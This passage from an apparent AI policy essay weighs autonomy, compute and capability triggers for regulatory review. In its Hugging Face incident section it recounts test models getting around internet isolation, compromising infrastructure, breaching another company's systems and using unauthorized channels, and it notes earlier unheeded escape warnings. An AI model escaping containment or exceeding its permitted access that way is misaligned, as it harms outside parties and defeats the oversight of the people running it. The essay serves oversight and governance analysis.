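The trigger uses the word "can" to avoid the directive's problem with intended use. An agent whose permissions let it delete a customer database meets the trigger even if its maker expects it only to read the data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) similarly recommends basing governance on how systems behave, not just on their category or intended function.

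"Consequential" is harder to define. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably know which of its actions are consequential. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a template charter in which an organization requires human review of actions above a set value, and of listed types of irreversible action whatever their value. Regulators could use both tests and add a third. For example, they could count an action as consequential if it costs more than $1,000, can't be undone within a day, or changes a system whose owner hasn't agreed. The $1,000 limit would have to apply to daily totals, or an agent could make a hundred payments of $900 without review.

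A "live" system is one that people outside the test depend on. Copies of a website that a developer makes for practice don't count.

Work on autonomous weapons suggests an objection to the requirement for approval of each action. A monograph from the US Army War College (2026) advises the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout the process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. One bank might spend a month setting narrow limits for an agent that then runs unattended, while another has a clerk who clicks "approve" 400 times a day. The first bank has probably used more judgment, yet only its agent would need review. Reviewing that agent is tolerable because reviewers can take its limits into account, but they would never see the second bank's agent.

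The first of three systems to test against the trigger is a chatbot with no tools. It doesn't meet the trigger because it only produces text, and somebody has to act on that text for it to affect the world. Osogami mentions a court document containing cases that ChatGPT had made up, but it was lawyers who filed it. The chatbot wouldn't meet the trigger even if it could explain how to make a biological weapon, which is a serious gap in the trigger.

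The second system is a coding agent that writes and runs programs on a copy of a company's software, in a test environment with no connection to anything else. It doesn't meet the trigger either, however freely it acts. Feng and colleagues think that such containment may justify even their highest level of autonomy. The agent would meet the trigger if its finished code went straight into the company's live product, but not if an engineer had to approve each change first.

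The last system is an agent with internet access that can log in to accounts, send messages and submit forms. It meets the trigger unless a person approves each of those actions. A travel assistant that can buy a nonrefundable $90 ticket without approval also meets it, because the purchase is irreversible. The trigger does not distinguish this assistant from an agent with administrator access to a hospital's network, just as the Pentagon's trigger does not distinguish a net launcher from a cruise missile. An agent that could only download public pages would not meet the trigger, but many browsing tools can also submit forms.

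### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing the hacking abilities of several of its models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and entered Hugging Face's systems. The main model was an internal-only research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

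OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on July 21.

All of this took place during testing. The Pentagon's approval before fielding would not have covered it, because the directive's definition of fielding leaves out tests. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities. Even without that exclusion, only the approval before formal development could have come early enough. At that stage, officials verify that there are plans to find out whether a weapon works, but none of the seven points they check is about whether the tests themselves could do harm. Weapon testers can choose a range with nobody on it,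 but a software test may be surrounded only by other software, which is what failed in July.

The draft trigger doesn't clearly do better. On paper, the models were in a closed environment, like the coding agent, so OpenAI could have concluded that they needed no review. That would have been wrong, because "can" covers what a system is able to do, but to see this, someone had to know that the environment wasn't closed.

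OpenAI said the behavior behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. The company also missed or failed to act on several warnings that models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of what the public knows about these warning signs comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

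Adding one sentence would improve the trigger: *a system counts as able to reach live systems unless its developer has shown that it can't.* After any escape, the developer would have to repair the environment and test it again to show this. With this rule, the agents would have needed review before the July tests, and the earlier escapes would have been a reason to stop. The coding agent's review would be quick if its computer had no network connection, and slower if it relied on filters to block access.

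A review might not have prevented the breach. The reviewers would probably have been OpenAI employees, and OpenAI already had the warnings. A mandatory review would have required a named person to look at the warnings and sign off, which is somewhat better than nobody acting, but that person could have signed off anyway.

OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails it uses for its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI made this claim about its own software after the event. If it is right, the models were under weaker supervision in testing than they would have been in public use. Testers had a reason for this, since safeguards can hide a model's abilities. But it means a review just before release would have come after the most dangerous stage.

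The existing triggers would have done little about the timing. A model of that scale had probably crossed the EU's compute threshold long before July, but a compute estimate doesn't show whether a test environment leaks. Under OpenAI's framework, a High-level model needs safeguards only before deployment, so it could have gone through these tests without them.

### Against compute and capability thresholds

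The table compares the three kinds of trigger, using the improved version of the draft.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Draft autonomy trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Earliest, because developers can forecast compute before training | Later, because testers need a version of the model | Before the first run with tools, whether or not anyone has tested the model's skills |
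| False alarms | Large models with no dangerous skill | Skilled models that can reach nothing important | Very many, including travel assistants |
| Missed cases | Small models with good training, and skill gained at run time | Skills that testers didn't look for or failed to bring out | Chatbots that give dangerous advice, and agents whose approvers don't pay attention |
| Ease of checking | Easy, from hardware records and arithmetic | Hard, because it takes expert testers | Easy for permissions, hard for the walls of a test environment |

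Checking permissions could be almost routine. Under the template charter, every tool call and action passes through a control point that records whether the system allowed it, denied it or sent it for review. An inspector could check a random sample of unapproved actions, but, as with weapon trials, finding no violations in a sample of 300 would rule out only violation rates above about 1%. The log also covers only what passes through the control point, and the agents in July communicated through unauthorized channels.

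The autonomy trigger shouldn't replace the others. If it did, a model that could walk a novice through making a biological weapon would escape review as long as it had no tools. The trigger also wouldn't give anyone notice before training, as a compute threshold can.

If review used both an autonomy trigger and a dangerous-skill trigger, someone would have to decide how to combine them. Suppose companies launch 1,000 AI products in a year, of which 900 can take consequential actions by themselves, 200 use models with a dangerous skill, and 190 do both. If either condition is enough, reviewers face 910 products and will spend most of their time on travel assistants. If both are necessary, they face 190, but they miss the 10 chatbots with a dangerous skill and any weak agent that someone has put in charge of a power grid. Requiring both would also save less work over time, as more products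 come to use models with dangerous skills.

It seems better to use each trigger for a different purpose. Regulators would use compute to learn which models are coming. A dangerous capability would trigger a review of the model's safeguards, whether or not the model had tools. Autonomy would trigger a separate review of the tools and environment whenever someone connected a model with such a capability to anything, including a test environment. Weak models would need that review only for a short list of uses, such as running power grids.

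Testers often run a hacking evaluation to find out whether a model has the dangerous skill, so they can't wait for the result before deciding whether to review the test. They would have to judge a new model by what earlier models could do and treat it as dangerous until the tests showed otherwise.

Developers would also resent, with some justification, having to ask permission for every evaluation, because waiting would delay the work that reveals dangers. A single approval could cover a test environment and every evaluation inside it, until someone changed the environment or a model got out.
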